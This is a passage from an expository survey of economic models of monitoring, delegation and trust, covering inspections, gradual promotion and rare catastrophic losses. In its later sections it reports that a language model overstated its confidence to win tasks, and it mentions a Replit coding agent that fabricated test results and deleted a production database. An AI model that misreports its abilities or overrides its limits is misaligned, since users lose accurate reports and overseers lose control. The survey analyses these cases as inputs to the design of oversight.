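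Even when recovery is possible, it may not happen. After a failure, the government may make no effort because it expects no further inspections, and the donor may never inspect because she expects no effort. Both expectations are correct, and the relationship ends. Achim and Knoepfle find that letting the government report an improvement can help, because a report prompts an inspection. Varas and colleagues mention a similar arrangement in New York, where restaurants that fail a hygiene inspection can get a quick second one. Reports have no effect while trust is high, because a government that dislikes inspections would then report whatever kept the inspectors away.

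### Cheaper inspections and the value of commitment

Achim and Knoepfle show that cheaper inspections can destroy the government's willingness to work, so the donor may not gain from them. In the version where the first failure ends the relationship, the reward for passing an inspection is a period in which the donor trusts the government without inspecting it. This period lasts 3.6 months if an inspection costs 0.05. If the cost falls to 0.01, the donor wants to check again sooner, and the reward shrinks to 1.7 months.

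Passing an inspection is worthwhile partly because of those easy months. More frequent inspections would strengthen the government's incentive if the reward for passing stayed the same, but they also reduce that reward. If the government was only just willing to make an effort, the smaller reward can outweigh the stronger incentive, and the equilibrium with effort disappears. The donor would like to promise longer intervals, but the government knows that she would break the promise as soon as inspecting became attractive. Varas and colleagues' regulator doesn't have this problem, because her factory earns the same on average however often she inspects, as long as it keeps trying.

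The donor would gain far more from commitment than from a cheaper inspection. If she could commit, and inspections were cheap enough to be worthwhile, she would fund the programme continuously and inspect at a constant rate, and the government would always make an effort. In the first example, where she inspected once a year on average in the middle region, that rate would be more than enough. She would get 1 a year from an honest official and spend 0.05 on inspections, leaving 0.95. Without commitment, the relationship is worth the equivalent of only 0.24 a year to her, even just after a passed inspection.

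How much of this applies to a principal depends on whether she can commit herself in advance. Varas and colleagues point to laws that require yearly aircraft inspections, and to regulators who oversee so many firms that they can be held to inspecting a certain share of them. A donor's promises are harder to enforce, and Achim and Knoepfle cite research finding that aid donors tended to keep paying even when recipients had broken the conditions. Their own analysis makes commitment especially valuable by assuming that both sides base their decisions only on the current level of trust. If the government could respond to a skipped inspection by stopping work, as the visa officer did, the donor would have a reason to inspect even when she expected good news.

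### Agents with more or less to lose

Monitoring can also rise and fall when the agent has no hidden type and no drifting quality. In *Optimal Dynamic Contracts with Moral Hazard and Costly Monitoring* (Piskorski and Westerfield, 2016), an agent runs a business for investors, who commit to a contract at the start. They can discourage him from harming the business for his own benefit by tying his pay to its results or by monitoring him. Good results increase his stake, which is the value to him of everything the contract still promises, and bad results reduce it. If it falls far enough, the investors may have to end the contract, which is costly for them too.

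Suppose the agent can secretly take a dollar from the business. Without monitoring, deterring theft requires his stake to fall by a dollar for every dollar that goes missing. But bad luck can also leave sales a dollar short, so an honest agent's stake swings with the market and may run out. With monitoring, the contract can reduce his stake by less for each missing dollar. If each stolen dollar carries a 5% chance that the investors catch him and he loses a $10 stake, he expects to lose 50 cents that way, and the contract has to take only the other 50. If his stake is worth $2, the same monitoring creates an expected loss of only 10 cents, and the contract has to take the other 90.

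A good record therefore makes monitoring more effective, because the agent has more to lose if caught, but also less necessary, because the end of the contract is further off. Piskorski and Westerfield find that monitoring need not steadily rise or fall as past performance improves. When being caught is a weak punishment relative to the cost of monitoring, investors monitor most at an intermediate level of performance.

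Fahim, Gervais and Krishna (2023), in *Monitoring in Dynamic Financial Contracts*, reach a similar result for a different kind of monitoring. Their investors pay for safeguards, such as reporting requirements, that make it harder to divert money, rather than trying to catch the agent afterwards. A firm's financial slack is the amount of bad luck it can absorb before the investors close it. When slack is close to zero, the firm is worth so little that the investors spend little on protecting it. As good results build up slack, the investors have more to protect and monitoring increases. As slack grows further, closure becomes less likely and monitoring declines, reaching its minimum when the firm is secure enough to start paying the agent.

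After a setback, investors monitor successful firms more closely and struggling firms less closely, so an observer who saw only one group would draw the wrong general conclusion about how monitoring responds to bad results. Fahim and colleagues also find that, at any given level of slack, investors monitor more productive firms more closely. Better performers could therefore be monitored more heavily than other firms, even though investors monitor each secure firm less as its own results improve.

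### Which assumptions produce the decline

An agent can differ from others in lasting ways and also drift. The regulator might not know at first whether a factory's recruiting succeeds 90% of the time or only half, and inspections would gradually show her which. She could then inspect less than at the start, but no less than she would inspect a factory she already knew to be a good recruiter. In Holmström's model, the weight the market gives each new result levels off in the same way when ability drifts.

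Whether a principal should keep reducing her checks therefore depends on how quickly the thing she checks can change. A five-year-old record may still be good evidence of an analyst's basic honesty, but a record that old is almost useless for judging the state of a factory that has had five foremen since.

The table compares the main models. "Deterrence" includes any check meant to keep the agent working.

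| Model | What changes over time | Can the principal commit? | Purpose of the check | Monitoring while results stay good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fault rate | Only the principal's knowledge | Not needed | Learning | Falls and then stops |
| Diamond | The borrower's future profits grow | Yes | Deterrence and screening | Stops once the rating is good |
| Bhaskar | Poor workers leave | No | Keeping poor workers from imitating good ones | Falls after probation |
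| Wong | The job becomes more valuable | Yes | Deterrence | Becomes rarer and more precise |
| Varas and colleagues, information | Quality drifts | Yes | Learning | Continues on fixed dates |
| Varas and colleagues, incentives | Quality drifts | Yes | Deterrence | Continues at a constant random rate |
| Work that prevents breakdowns | Nothing | Yes | Deterrence | Continues at a constant random rate |
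| Work that produces breakthroughs | Nothing | Yes | Deterrence | Continues at regular intervals |
| Achim and Knoepfle | Quality drifts | No | Learning | Stops after each pass, then resumes |
| Piskorski and Westerfield | The agent's stake follows results | Yes | Deterrence with gentler incentive pay | Can rise before it falls |

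## Models in which the agent gains authority as trust grows

When a manager comes to trust an analyst, she usually reads fewer of his reports and also gives him larger clients, so a betrayal would do her more harm. The trust game left this out because every account put the same amount at risk. If accounts differ in size, an opportunist may wait for a large one before he betrays her, and the manager has to allow for this when she decides which accounts to give him.

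### Honest advice on small matters

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a decision maker who faces decisions of varying importance and relies on an adviser without knowing his motives. The adviser may be a friend, who wants her to decide well, or an enemy, who wants her to decide badly. He cannot become credible by making promises, only by giving her accurate and useful advice.

Suppose a decision-maker is 80% sure that her adviser is a friend rather than an enemy. She has two decisions to make, the first of importance 1 and the second of importance 10. On a decision of importance *x*, she gains *x* if the advice is true and loses *x* if it is false. An enemy's payoff is the negative of hers. Once she catches him lying, she ignores him, and both get nothing from later decisions.

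An enemy who lies about the first matter gains 1 and nothing more. If he tells the truth, he loses 1 but keeps her trust, and he then gains 10 by lying about the second matter, for a total of 9. So he is honest about the small matter and lies about the large one. If the large matter comes first, he lies at once, because lying gains him 10, while honesty would leave him with a total of −9 even after he gained 1 from lying about the small matter. In general, he waits only if the later matter is more than twice as important as the present one.

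The order also determines what she learns. True advice on the small matter leaves her estimate at 80%, because a friend and an enemy would both have given it. She is still right to follow his advice on the large matter, because her expected gain is 6. But if the large matter came first, true advice on it would prove that he was a friend.

In a longer relationship, she may not know when a large matter will come. If one matter in ten has importance 20, the rest have importance 1, and the enemy's discount factor is 0.9, he tells the truth until the first large matter, when he lies. On average, she hears nine pieces of true advice before the lie.

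Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) find a similar pattern when the adversary is known to be hostile. In their model, a spy may or may not have intelligence about a target. If he has it, he waits a while before using it so that he appears ignorant, and the target begins to act more openly.

### Raising the stakes gradually

An enemy can save his lie for a large matter only if someone gives him one, so a principal who controls the stakes can start small. Several economists have studied how she should then raise them. Kreps (2018), in *Screening for Mr. Good Bob*, considers a partner who might prefer to treat the principal badly. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting Small in Project Choice*, let the agent's type vary continuously and have the principal choose the size of the project each period.

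In Sobel's model the enemy's lie comes to light, but in *Under Suspicion* (2023) Kolb and Madsen study betrayals that can stay hidden. An organisation suspects an agent of disloyalty. A disloyal agent can undermine it repeatedly, and it catches him only by chance. The organisation's best policy is to raise the stakes gradually while it does not trust him, then make a single jump to the higher stakes of a trusted phase. Kolb and Madsen find that it follows the same path even if it cannot commit to one in advance.

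A simplified example shows how both the gradual rise and the jump can come about. Suppose a loyal agent earns the organisation 1 a year per unit of stakes, while a disloyal agent who undermines it costs it 3 per unit and gains 1 himself. Each year that he does so, the organisation has a 10% chance of catching and dismissing him. Full authority means stakes of 100, both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, and there is a 60% chance that the agent is loyal. The organisation would then lose money on average if it gave the agent full authority at once.

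The principal could instead hold the stakes at 10 for ten years and then promote the agent if it never caught him misbehaving. But full authority will be worth about 526 to a disloyal agent when he gets it. In the last year of the trial, a 10% chance of losing the promotion is an expected loss of 47 after discounting, so he will not risk it for a gain of 10. The expected loss is 43 the year before, 38 the year before that, and still 18 in the first year. He therefore behaves perfectly for ten years, and his clean record does not distinguish him from a loyal agent.

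To catch disloyal agents early, the organisation has to give them something worth taking, but it also wants to keep the stakes low while it knows little about them. The lowest stakes that tempt a disloyal agent in every year of the trial start at 18 and rise by about 11% a year to 47. Larger raises during the trial would give him a reason to wait. The last raise, from 47 to 100, can be much larger because nothing better will follow it. At full stakes he gains 100 a year by undermining the organisation and risks only 47, so he stops waiting.

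The table shows results for an agent never caught undermining the organisation, on the assumption that a disloyal agent does so every year. With these figures, the best length for this kind of trial is about ten years.

| Year | Stakes | Chance that he is loyal | Expected damage that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 60% | 22 |
| 4 | 25 | 67% | 25 |
| 7 | 35 | 74% | 27 |
| 10 | 47 | 79% | 29 |
| 11 | 100 | 81% | 57 |
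| 21 | 100 | 93% | 22 |

The expected damage nearly doubles in the first year of full trust, when the agent's reputation is better than it has ever been. Almost one in five agents who reach that point is disloyal. The organisation still gains by promoting them all, because the loyal agents earn it more than the disloyal ones cost it. But the expected damage takes another ten years to fall back to its level at the start of the trial, and the organisation might not survive that long if a single act could ruin it.

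In Kolb and Madsen's equilibrium, the disloyal agent varies how intensively he undermines the organisation, with no steady rise or fall over time. A quiet period is therefore weak evidence that the danger has passed.

Starting small can also encourage the agent to behave well, since he has more reason to protect his reputation when larger stakes lie ahead. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* uses it this way. In its online experiments, principals earned more when the stakes started small and grew than when they stayed equal. Smaller starting stakes give the agent a stronger incentive to behave. That is good for a principal who mainly wants honest work in the early periods, but the same incentive made the ten-year trial at stakes of 10 useless as a test.

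### Good results under suspicion

A principal deciding whether to expand an agent's authority often has performance figures to go on, as well as a record free of scandal. In the startup model of Ekmekci and colleagues, the figures are least reliable just before the investor acts on them.

Suppose viable startups perform at 100 on average, and unviable ones perform at 0 unless they spend money to imitate viable ones. If the investor thinks a startup is 90% likely to be viable, it has no need to imitate, so its expected performance is 90. If her confidence falls to 70%, an unviable startup imitates a fifth of the time, and expected performance falls to 76. At 50%, where she is ready to withdraw, an unviable startup might imitate nine-tenths of the time. Expected performance is then 95, higher than when her confidence was 90%. Strong performance at this point does little to restore her trust,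 because she expects it from both viable and unviable startups.

A manager who promotes an analyst once his figures pass some mark gives him a similar reason to inflate them just below it.

An investor who can withdraw at short notice gains no more from very precise figures than from none, so she does better with moderately noisy ones. Having fewer chances to withdraw can also help her. An unviable startup then has less to fear from a bad month and does less to imitate a viable one, so more precise figures do reveal what it is. Ekmekci and colleagues conclude that rules requiring very detailed disclosure could hurt investors.

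### An agent that reports its own confidence

A software engineer who uses an AI coding agent can ask it, before each task, how likely it is to succeed. If she believes the answer, the agent in effect helps decide its own authority. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that knows its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. An honest agent reports the truth. A strategic agent cares only about its fees, which it collects even when it fails.

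Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to the engineer. Doing it herself costs 5 and always works, while delegating it costs 2, so she should delegate if the chance of success is above 70%. The agent succeeds 90% of the time on tasks that suit it and 30% of the time on others, and 60% of tasks suit it. She thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic.

If she delegates only after a high report, a strategic agent with nothing to gain from a later reputation will always report high. Even so, 75% of high reports come from suitable tasks, which will succeed, so she delegates. If she thought the agent had only a 20% chance of being honest, a high report would imply a 69% chance of success, and she would do every task herself. Greater ability can make up for doubts about honesty. If 70% of tasks suited the agent, she would delegate after a high report even if she knew the agent was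 strategic.

Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents never report honestly in equilibrium. If the principal expected every agent to be honest, she would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck, so a strategic agent could falsely give a high report without hurting its reputation for honesty.

The engineer sees how well the agent does only on tasks she delegates. An agent that expects to fail can avoid a failure on its record by reporting low confidence, so that she doesn't give it the task. If she expects every strategic agent to overstate its confidence, a low report also convinces her that this agent is honest, and she will trust it with the next task. In some equilibria, an agent reports low confidence even when it has a good chance of success, but only if she believes that honest agents are a minority. An agent that cares little enough about the future always overstates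 its confidence. The engineer can therefore learn little from a record of completed tasks about the tasks the agent avoided, as with the managers in Holmström's model who turn down risky projects.

Arghal and colleagues also put a language model in the agent's role and gave it its true chance of success, so any false report had to come from its incentives. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it was told it would probably fail. In cases where the theory predicted constant bluffing, it bluffed less often, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate and how safe its reputation was. On real tasks, where it had to judge its own accuracy, the incentive to win work made its reports less accurate and less informative.

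By the paper's calculation, reports like these would destroy 68% of the gains from delegation. A user who understood the agent's motives could recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports lack the rest of the information she needs. The calculation assumes two periods and a user who considers only the current task, so she never delegates in order to learn.

### Authority as payment

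In the models discussed so far, the agent gains authority because the principal thinks better of him, but she may also grant it because she owes it to him. In *Power dynamics in organizations* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2017), the principal knows the agent's bias but not which projects are available. She cannot pay him for choosing well, so she promises him authority instead.

An earlier draft, *The Burden of Past Promises* (2014), sets out the bargain in detail. Suppose the owner of a firm can choose a safe project worth 2 to her and 2 to her employee, or let him choose. His favourite project is worth 4 to him and 1 to her. Her favourite is worth 4 to her and 1 to him, but it is available only half the time, and only he can see when. If he picks his own favourite, she cannot tell whether hers was available.

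To motivate the employee, the employer keeps a running account of what she has promised him, measured as his average payoff per period from now on. If the account starts at 2.5 and the discount factor is 0.9, it rises to 2.67 when he chooses her project and falls to 2.33 when he chooses his own. After six choices in a row in her favour, it stands at 3.82. The most she can give him is 4, by letting him do as he likes for good, so she can keep a promise of 3.82 only by giving him a 41% chance of permanent freedom immediately. If he chooses his own project three times in a row at the start, the account falls below 2, and by then he has lost his discretion for good. An employee who always put her first would have a one in eight chance of starting this way through bad luck alone.

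The owner earns an average of 2.5 per period while the employee serves her interests. She earns 2 if she takes the decisions back and chooses the safe project, but only 1 if she rewards him with permanent freedom. She therefore ends up earning less with the employee who has the better record, and she knew this when she promised the reward. The promise was still worth making because it led him to make good decisions in the meantime. Both the reward and the punishment reduce her earnings, while the prospect of them motivates him at no loss to her, so she puts them off as long as she can. Li and colleagues prove that she must eventually deliver one or the other, and that the firm's performance declines either way.

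Sears kept printing its mail-order catalogue for years after analysts had urged it to stop. According to Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017), the catalogue division had earned so much power through its past success that the company's leaders could not overrule it. In an extension of the model, the owner may likewise delay or reject a better project that everyone can see, to keep her promises. The Sears case is consistent with this theory, but also with the leaders simply being slow to act. Powell points out that a manager could break such promises, but her staff would then have little reason to consider the firm's interests.

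If the owner can pay bonuses freely, the decline disappears, as it did for the visa officer. The owner then delegates on the same terms in every period and rewards the employee's good record with money instead of more authority.

### Authority that shrinks

The owner's promise of permanent freedom is believable because she earns 1 per period by keeping it and would earn nothing if the employee left. If his favourite projects lost her money, he would not believe the promise, because he would expect her to end the arrangement eventually.

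*Repeated delegation* (Lipnowski and Ramos, 2020) studies a principal who relies on an agent to assess projects. The agent would like to fund all of them, good or bad. The principal rewards his restraint today by letting him fund some bad projects later, but she cannot commit to doing so indefinitely. The best arrangements work like a capital budget with two regimes, and the agent inevitably loses autonomy over time. Lipnowski and Ramos interpret this as the life cycle of an organisation that grows more conservative with age, earning less revenue but a higher return on what it spends.

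In Martellini and Menzio's model of hiring, the agent is biased against some applicants, and the principal disciplines him by changing the probability that she will take the decision away from him. Once she takes it, she never gives it back, and she hires every applicant.

An agent can therefore gain or lose authority even if the principal's opinion of his character doesn't change. In Li and colleagues' model, the agent eventually has either full authority or none, and early luck helps determine which.

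### Promotion that also brings lighter checking

In the ten-year trial, the organisation's chance of catching a disloyal agent stayed at 10% after it promoted him. Suppose instead that promotion cuts this chance to 2%, as in a delegation ratchet, and that the agent knows this in advance.

Full authority is then worth about 847 to a disloyal agent instead of 526. If he misbehaved in the last year of the trial, he would lose 76 on average, more than the 47 he could gain. The expected loss also exceeds the gain in every earlier year, so he now behaves perfectly until his promotion. The prospect of lighter checking therefore weakens the evidence for trusting him ten years before that checking begins. An organisation that read his record as before would think him 81% likely to be loyal when the true figure was still 60%, and it would lose an average of 60 in the first year at full stakes.

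The organisation could restore the test by raising the stakes during the trial, to 76 in the final year, but it would suffer more damage before it knew whom to trust. It could instead promise to keep checking promoted agents as often as before. That promise helps only if agents believe it, and an organisation known for rarely checking its senior people will have trouble persuading them.

These models also differ on what should happen when a trusted agent's conduct turns bad. In Kolb and Madsen's model, the organisation has no reason to keep an agent it has caught undermining it. In Li and colleagues' model, the owner leaves her employee in charge even when everyone can see that he chooses badly, because his authority is a reward for earlier work. A manager who already pays her analyst generous bonuses cannot easily use that reason to leave him his largest clients after his work has got worse.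 She needs another reason, such as evidence that the decline was bad luck.

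## Rare catastrophic losses and what the models assume about them

A principal can absorb most of the losses in these models. The manager loses 100 on a faulty report, or a bank writes off one loan. But suppose one report in ten thousand contained a mistake that bankrupted the firm. The manager could read only sound reports for her whole career and still not know whether her analyst would one day make that mistake. Such a loss can violate the assumptions behind the advice to check a proven agent less.

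| Assumption | A model that makes it |
|---|---|
| One fault does limited damage | Ahmadzadeh: a wrong visa decision costs the authority only what a right one would have earned it, whatever the applicant goes on to do |
| The relationship survives a fault | Achim and Knoepfle: a donor who discovers corruption can resume funding later |
| Losing the relationship is the agent's worst penalty | Diamond: a bank that catches a company gambling can only refuse it credit |
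| A check reveals any fault | Ahmadzadeh: an audit shows whether the officer read the file and what he learned from it |
| Future tasks resemble past ones | The rule of succession: every report has the same fault rate |

Some models relax one of these assumptions. Sobel lets the stakes vary, Wong allows for unreliable evidence, and the models of drifting quality let the agent change. A catastrophe can violate all five assumptions at once. It may end the relationship by destroying the firm, and the damage would far exceed any penalty the agent could suffer. A check may miss the cause, which may lie in a kind of task the agent has never done.

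### What a clean record can rule out

If an agent has no wish to do harm and fails each task independently with probability *θ*, he completes *n* tasks without a failure with probability (1 − *θ*)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when *θ* is about 3/*n* and lower when *θ* is higher, so after *n* tasks without a failure, the principal can rule out failure rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urge surgeons to remember the rule of three when they read about an operation with no reported complications, or when they have not yet had a disaster themselves. After 60 operations without a disaster, a surgeon can rule out only disaster rates above 5%. After 1,000 tasks without one, the limit is 0.3%, and ruling out rates above one in a million takes three million such tasks.

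To calculate how likely it is that her agent has a rare defect, the manager needs a prior probability, which the limit does not provide. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he has a defect that causes a disaster once in 10,000 tasks, and that otherwise he never causes one. An agent with the defect has about a 90.5% chance of getting through 1,000 tasks without a disaster. A clean record of that length therefore lowers the probability of the defect only from 10% to 9.1%. If the defect caused a failure once in 50 tasks, the same record would lower its probability to about one in five billion.

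If each disaster costs one million, the expected loss on the next unchecked task is about 9.1 (9.1% × 1/10,000 × 1,000,000), down from 10 before the agent had done any work. A check that costs 1 and always catches the problem in time still saves, on average, about nine times its cost.

The next table compares four defects, each with a 10% prior probability. Those that cause failures less often do proportionally more damage each time, so all four start with an expected loss of 10 per task. The last column gives the length of clean record at which a check costing 1 is no longer worthwhile under the one-period rule.

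| How often the defect causes a failure | Loss per failure | Chance of the defect after 1,000 clean tasks | Clean tasks needed before checking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 5,000 | Almost zero | 119 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3.9% | 2,397 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 9.1% | 23,978 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 9.99% | About 2.4 million |

On the first day, these defects are equally worth checking for. After a few months of good work, the manager can reasonably stop checking for the most frequent one, but has almost as much reason as before to check for the two rarest.

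Engineers run into the same limit when they try to show that software is safe. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners, which allows less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The figure is not as extravagant as it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But if a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and an observer has no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

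*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

The program therefore has an even chance of failing before it doubles its record of running without failure. An observer would have to see it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to expect an even chance of a billion more.

Fixing faults as they are found improves reliability less and less. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examine, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and the ones that remain cause failures only rarely. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, so a principal cannot simply apply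 the old record to the repaired version.

Very high confidence therefore has to come mainly from what the observer believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini accept this as long as the belief has a scientific basis, but they find the usual grounds too weak. A developer's past successes, for example, are few and may come from projects unlike the current one.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then about the test itself, including the procedure that decides whether each output was correct. Littlewood and Strigini also say that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence, and that they never set a fixed one, though some readers assumed they had. They distinguish the claim that a program fails very rarely from the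 claim that it has no faults, which good development practice may support. The 90% chance that the manager's agent has no defect is a claim of the second kind, and 1,000 clean tasks raise that chance by less than one percentage point.

### Results that hide the risk

Software engineers want to find rare failures, but a fund manager may deliberately take on the risk of a rare loss because it improves his results in every year that the loss does not occur.

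Foster and Young (2007), in *Hedge Fund Wizards*, invent a man called Oz, who has no investment record and raises $100 million. He sells options that oblige the fund to pay $110 million if some unlikely event happens within the year, such as a Category 5 hurricane hitting Florida. The market prices the event at a 10% chance, so he collects $11 million. He then buys $110 million of Treasury bills paying 4% to cover the possible payout. In nine years out of ten the event doesn't happen, the fund earns 15.4% before expenses, and Oz nets over $3 million in fees. When it does happen, his investors lose nearly everything. He has almost a 60% chance of going five years without a loss.

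Suppose an investor initially thinks her manager is equally likely to be another Oz or a genuine expert who earns the same returns safely. After five perfect years, she should still think there is a 37% chance that he is another Oz. A more cautious Oz could sell options on an event with a 1% chance of happening each year. This would add only about 1% a year to the fund's returns, but he would have a 95% chance of five perfect years. After those five years, she should still think there is a 49% chance that he is an Oz.

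Foster and Young later proved in *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010) that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones on the basis of their returns alone. Postponing bonuses, or taking them back after a loss, does not solve the problem unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategies. They also find that unskilled managers can capture a sizeable share of the fees meant for skilled ones, even with outright penalties for poor results.

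An investor who read Oz's option contracts would understand the risk in Oz's first year, but an audit of his returns would show only that they were accurate. If the analyst's reports can hide a risk in the same way, the manager learns more by examining how the analyst reached one conclusion than by counting how many turned out well.

The economist Raghuram Rajan calls such returns "fake alpha", a term quoted in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*. Alpha is the fund industry's word for returns beyond a fair reward for the risk taken. In the model of *Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps* (2015), star funds exploit their status by exposing investors to tail risk, so a better reputation can come with more hidden risk.

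### Agents who wait for large stakes

An agent can also keep his record clean by behaving well until the stakes are high. Sobel's enemy does this, as does Kolb and Madsen's disloyal agent when a promotion is worth waiting for. Suppose a bad agent does perfect work on small tasks and betrays the principal only when a million is at stake. Since a good agent also does perfect work on small tasks, the likelihood ratio (the probability of the evidence if the agent is bad divided by its probability if he is good) is 1. A principal who starts with a 10% suspicion should still have a 10% suspicion after any number of clean small tasks.

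The 3/*n* rule would mislead her badly, because *n* should count only tasks on which he had a reason to misbehave, and so far there have been none.

A spotless record can count against an agent. Suppose good agents make an honest slip in one small task in 1,000, while a bad agent is careful enough to make none because he is waiting for a larger opportunity. A good agent then has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 small tasks without a slip, so a spotless record over those tasks raises the probability that the agent is bad from 10% to 23%.

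In the trust game, the prospect of future business lowers the reputation the manager needs for the first of ten accounts to *q*¹⁰, where *q* is *L*/(*L* + *G*). The required reputation is about 35% when a betrayal costs nine times what an honest account earns (*q* = 0.9), and about 99% when it costs 999 times as much (*q* = 0.999).

More accounts still help, but very slowly. In the earlier case, a 1% chance that the agent is committed was enough when 44 accounts remained, but here about 4,600 must remain.

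### When the agent cannot pay for the damage

Some principals try to prevent disasters by punishing the agent when one happens. But an oil spill or a bank failure can cost far more than the people responsible will ever own. In *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2010) work out the best contract for an agent who can reduce the chance of large accidents but cannot pay for them. In their model, the principal sees every accident but not how careful the agent was.

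Suppose a manager runs a chemical plant. Neglecting safety saves him effort worth 1 a year and raises the chance of an accident from 2% to 12% a year. To make care worthwhile, an accident has to cost him at least 1/0.1, or 10, from his stake in the contract. The required penalty is 10 whether an accident does a thousand or a billion in damage to the public, because that damage is not part of the calculation.

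The agent's stake cannot fall below zero. If it is 15 and an accident takes away 10, the remaining 5 is too little to deter him again from neglecting the plant. The principal therefore has to halve the operation, so that neglect saves him only half as much effort and a penalty of 5 is enough. She does this even though, under this contract, he was being careful and the accident was bad luck.

As accident-free time passes, the agent's stake grows, and once it is large enough the principal lets the operation expand. If the good record continues, she starts to pay him. After an accident she stops the payments, and further accidents stop the expansion too. The agent's authority grows with his record, as in a delegation ratchet, but here it shrinks again after accidents. Because the model has no hidden types, the record measures how much he has to lose and does not change her opinion of him.

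By the same arithmetic, the threat of dismissal after an accident fails to deter neglect when the disaster is very rare. If care reduces the yearly chance of an accident only from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000, the penalty has to be 10,000 times what the agent saves in a year by neglecting safety. Hardly any job is worth that much, so the principal has to check the care itself. If inspections gave a negligent agent a 10% chance each year of losing his job, a job worth 10 times his yearly saving would again be enough to deter him.

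Biais and colleagues model losses much larger than the agent's wealth, but they keep the usual assumptions that the damage is proportional to the size of the operation, that the principal can always cover it, and that she learns of it at once. They argue that regulators should tie the scale of a bank's activities to its capital, and that capital rules are not enough without rules on managers' pay.

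### Failures that come in clusters

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that tasks fail independently. Suppose an analyst completed 1,000 clean tasks over 50 days, and that his failures come from something that affects a whole day's work, such as a corrupted data feed. The record then contains only 50 independent trials. It rules out a bad-day rate above about 6%, but it is much weaker evidence about individual tasks than the usual 0.3% limit implies.

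One failure by an AI agent may make others more likely, because an error can remain in the material the agent works from. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, test this idea on records of coding agents and of agents performing multi-step tasks. They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. In both sets of records, it predicted new failures better than a similar model that ignored past incidents. They call these tests exploratory, and the coding comparison used only 52 incidents, with provisional labels.

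Clustering can greatly magnify the effect of a small change in an agent's behaviour. If each incident triggers an average of 0.5 others, a single incident leads to a total of two, including the first. Raising that average to 0.75 doubles the total to four.

Yan and colleagues then build a simulated project in which a supervisor can let an AI agent run by itself or hand control to a human who works with the AI's help and checks its output. They assume that checking makes incidents less likely to trigger others. A learning program found a policy that gives control to the human more readily after incidents and returns it to the AI as their effect fades. This policy did better than leaving either one in charge throughout.

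The share of time under human control depended strongly on how much incidents clustered. In runs that started with the AI in charge, the human had control 46% of the time in the main case, 0.9% when incidents triggered others half as strongly, and 74% when they triggered others one and a half times as strongly. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its normal level cut the human's share from 76% to 14% and made incidents more frequent.

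Under this policy, trust can fall as well as rise, and small incidents serve as warnings of more. Serious losses sometimes follow such warnings. Yan and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that had fabricated data and test results before it deleted a production database in July 2025. But their model covers only part of the problem, because it assumes that the supervisor sees every incident immediately and that neither checking nor the agent's recent history affects how severe an incident is. It also assumes that handovers take a random amount of time, so it does not apply to critical incidents that call for an immediate override. If the first incident is the catastrophe and it follows a long quiet period, the supervisor will have moved towards trusting the agent by the time it happens.

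### Putting the tail into the calculation

A defender of the theory can reply that Bayesian reasoning already accounts for rare catastrophic losses. In the rare-defect example, Bayes' rule showed that the manager should keep checking. Even the rule of succession leads to suitable caution when the loss is set correctly. Under the one-period rule, raising the loss from 100 to one million moves her stopping point from 98 clean reports to 999,998. On this view, the theory is sound, and the mistake is to apply conclusions from models with small, equal losses to work where losses can be enormous.

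Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, support this approach for events that have not yet happened. They warn that basing a decision on a 95% upper limit, as a precaution, can backfire. After 1,000 clean tasks, the limit of 0.3% would imply an expected loss of 3,000 on a task that could lose a million. The manager would refuse such a task if it earned her 1,000, although the expected loss with the 10% prior is only about 9. Their advice is that "it is better to be candid than conservative", which means putting all the available information into the prior and using the full range of uncertainty that results.

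The reply is correct, but it makes the decision depend almost entirely on the prior. If the manager starts with a 10% chance that the agent has the defect and a colleague starts with 1%, seeing the same 1,000 clean tasks hardly changes either estimate. The manager's expected loss is then 9.1, so she should check the next task, while the colleague's is 0.91, so he should not.

Supposedly neutral priors give different estimates of the expected loss. The flat prior behind the rule of succession puts the failure rate after 1,000 clean tasks at about 0.1%, for an expected loss of about 1,000 per task. Another common choice, Beta(0.5, 0.5), halves both figures.

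So the manager has to look outside the agent's own record. She might ask how often similar agents have caused disasters, whether there have been near misses, or what could go wrong in the way he works. She also has to allow for the danger from the start. If she considers only analysts with fault rates of 2% and 8%, she gives zero probability to an analyst who is nearly perfect on ordinary work but causes a disaster once in 10,000 tasks, and no number of clean reports will change that.

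### What the remedies cost

The cheapest improvement is often to base checks on the possible loss from each task as well as on the agent's record. Suppose that ten of the next 1,000 tasks could each cause a loss of a million, and the others could each cause a loss of at most 100. After 1,000 clean tasks, checking the ten large ones for the rare defect costs 10 and saves an expected 91, while checking the other 990 costs 990 and saves an expected total of less than 1.

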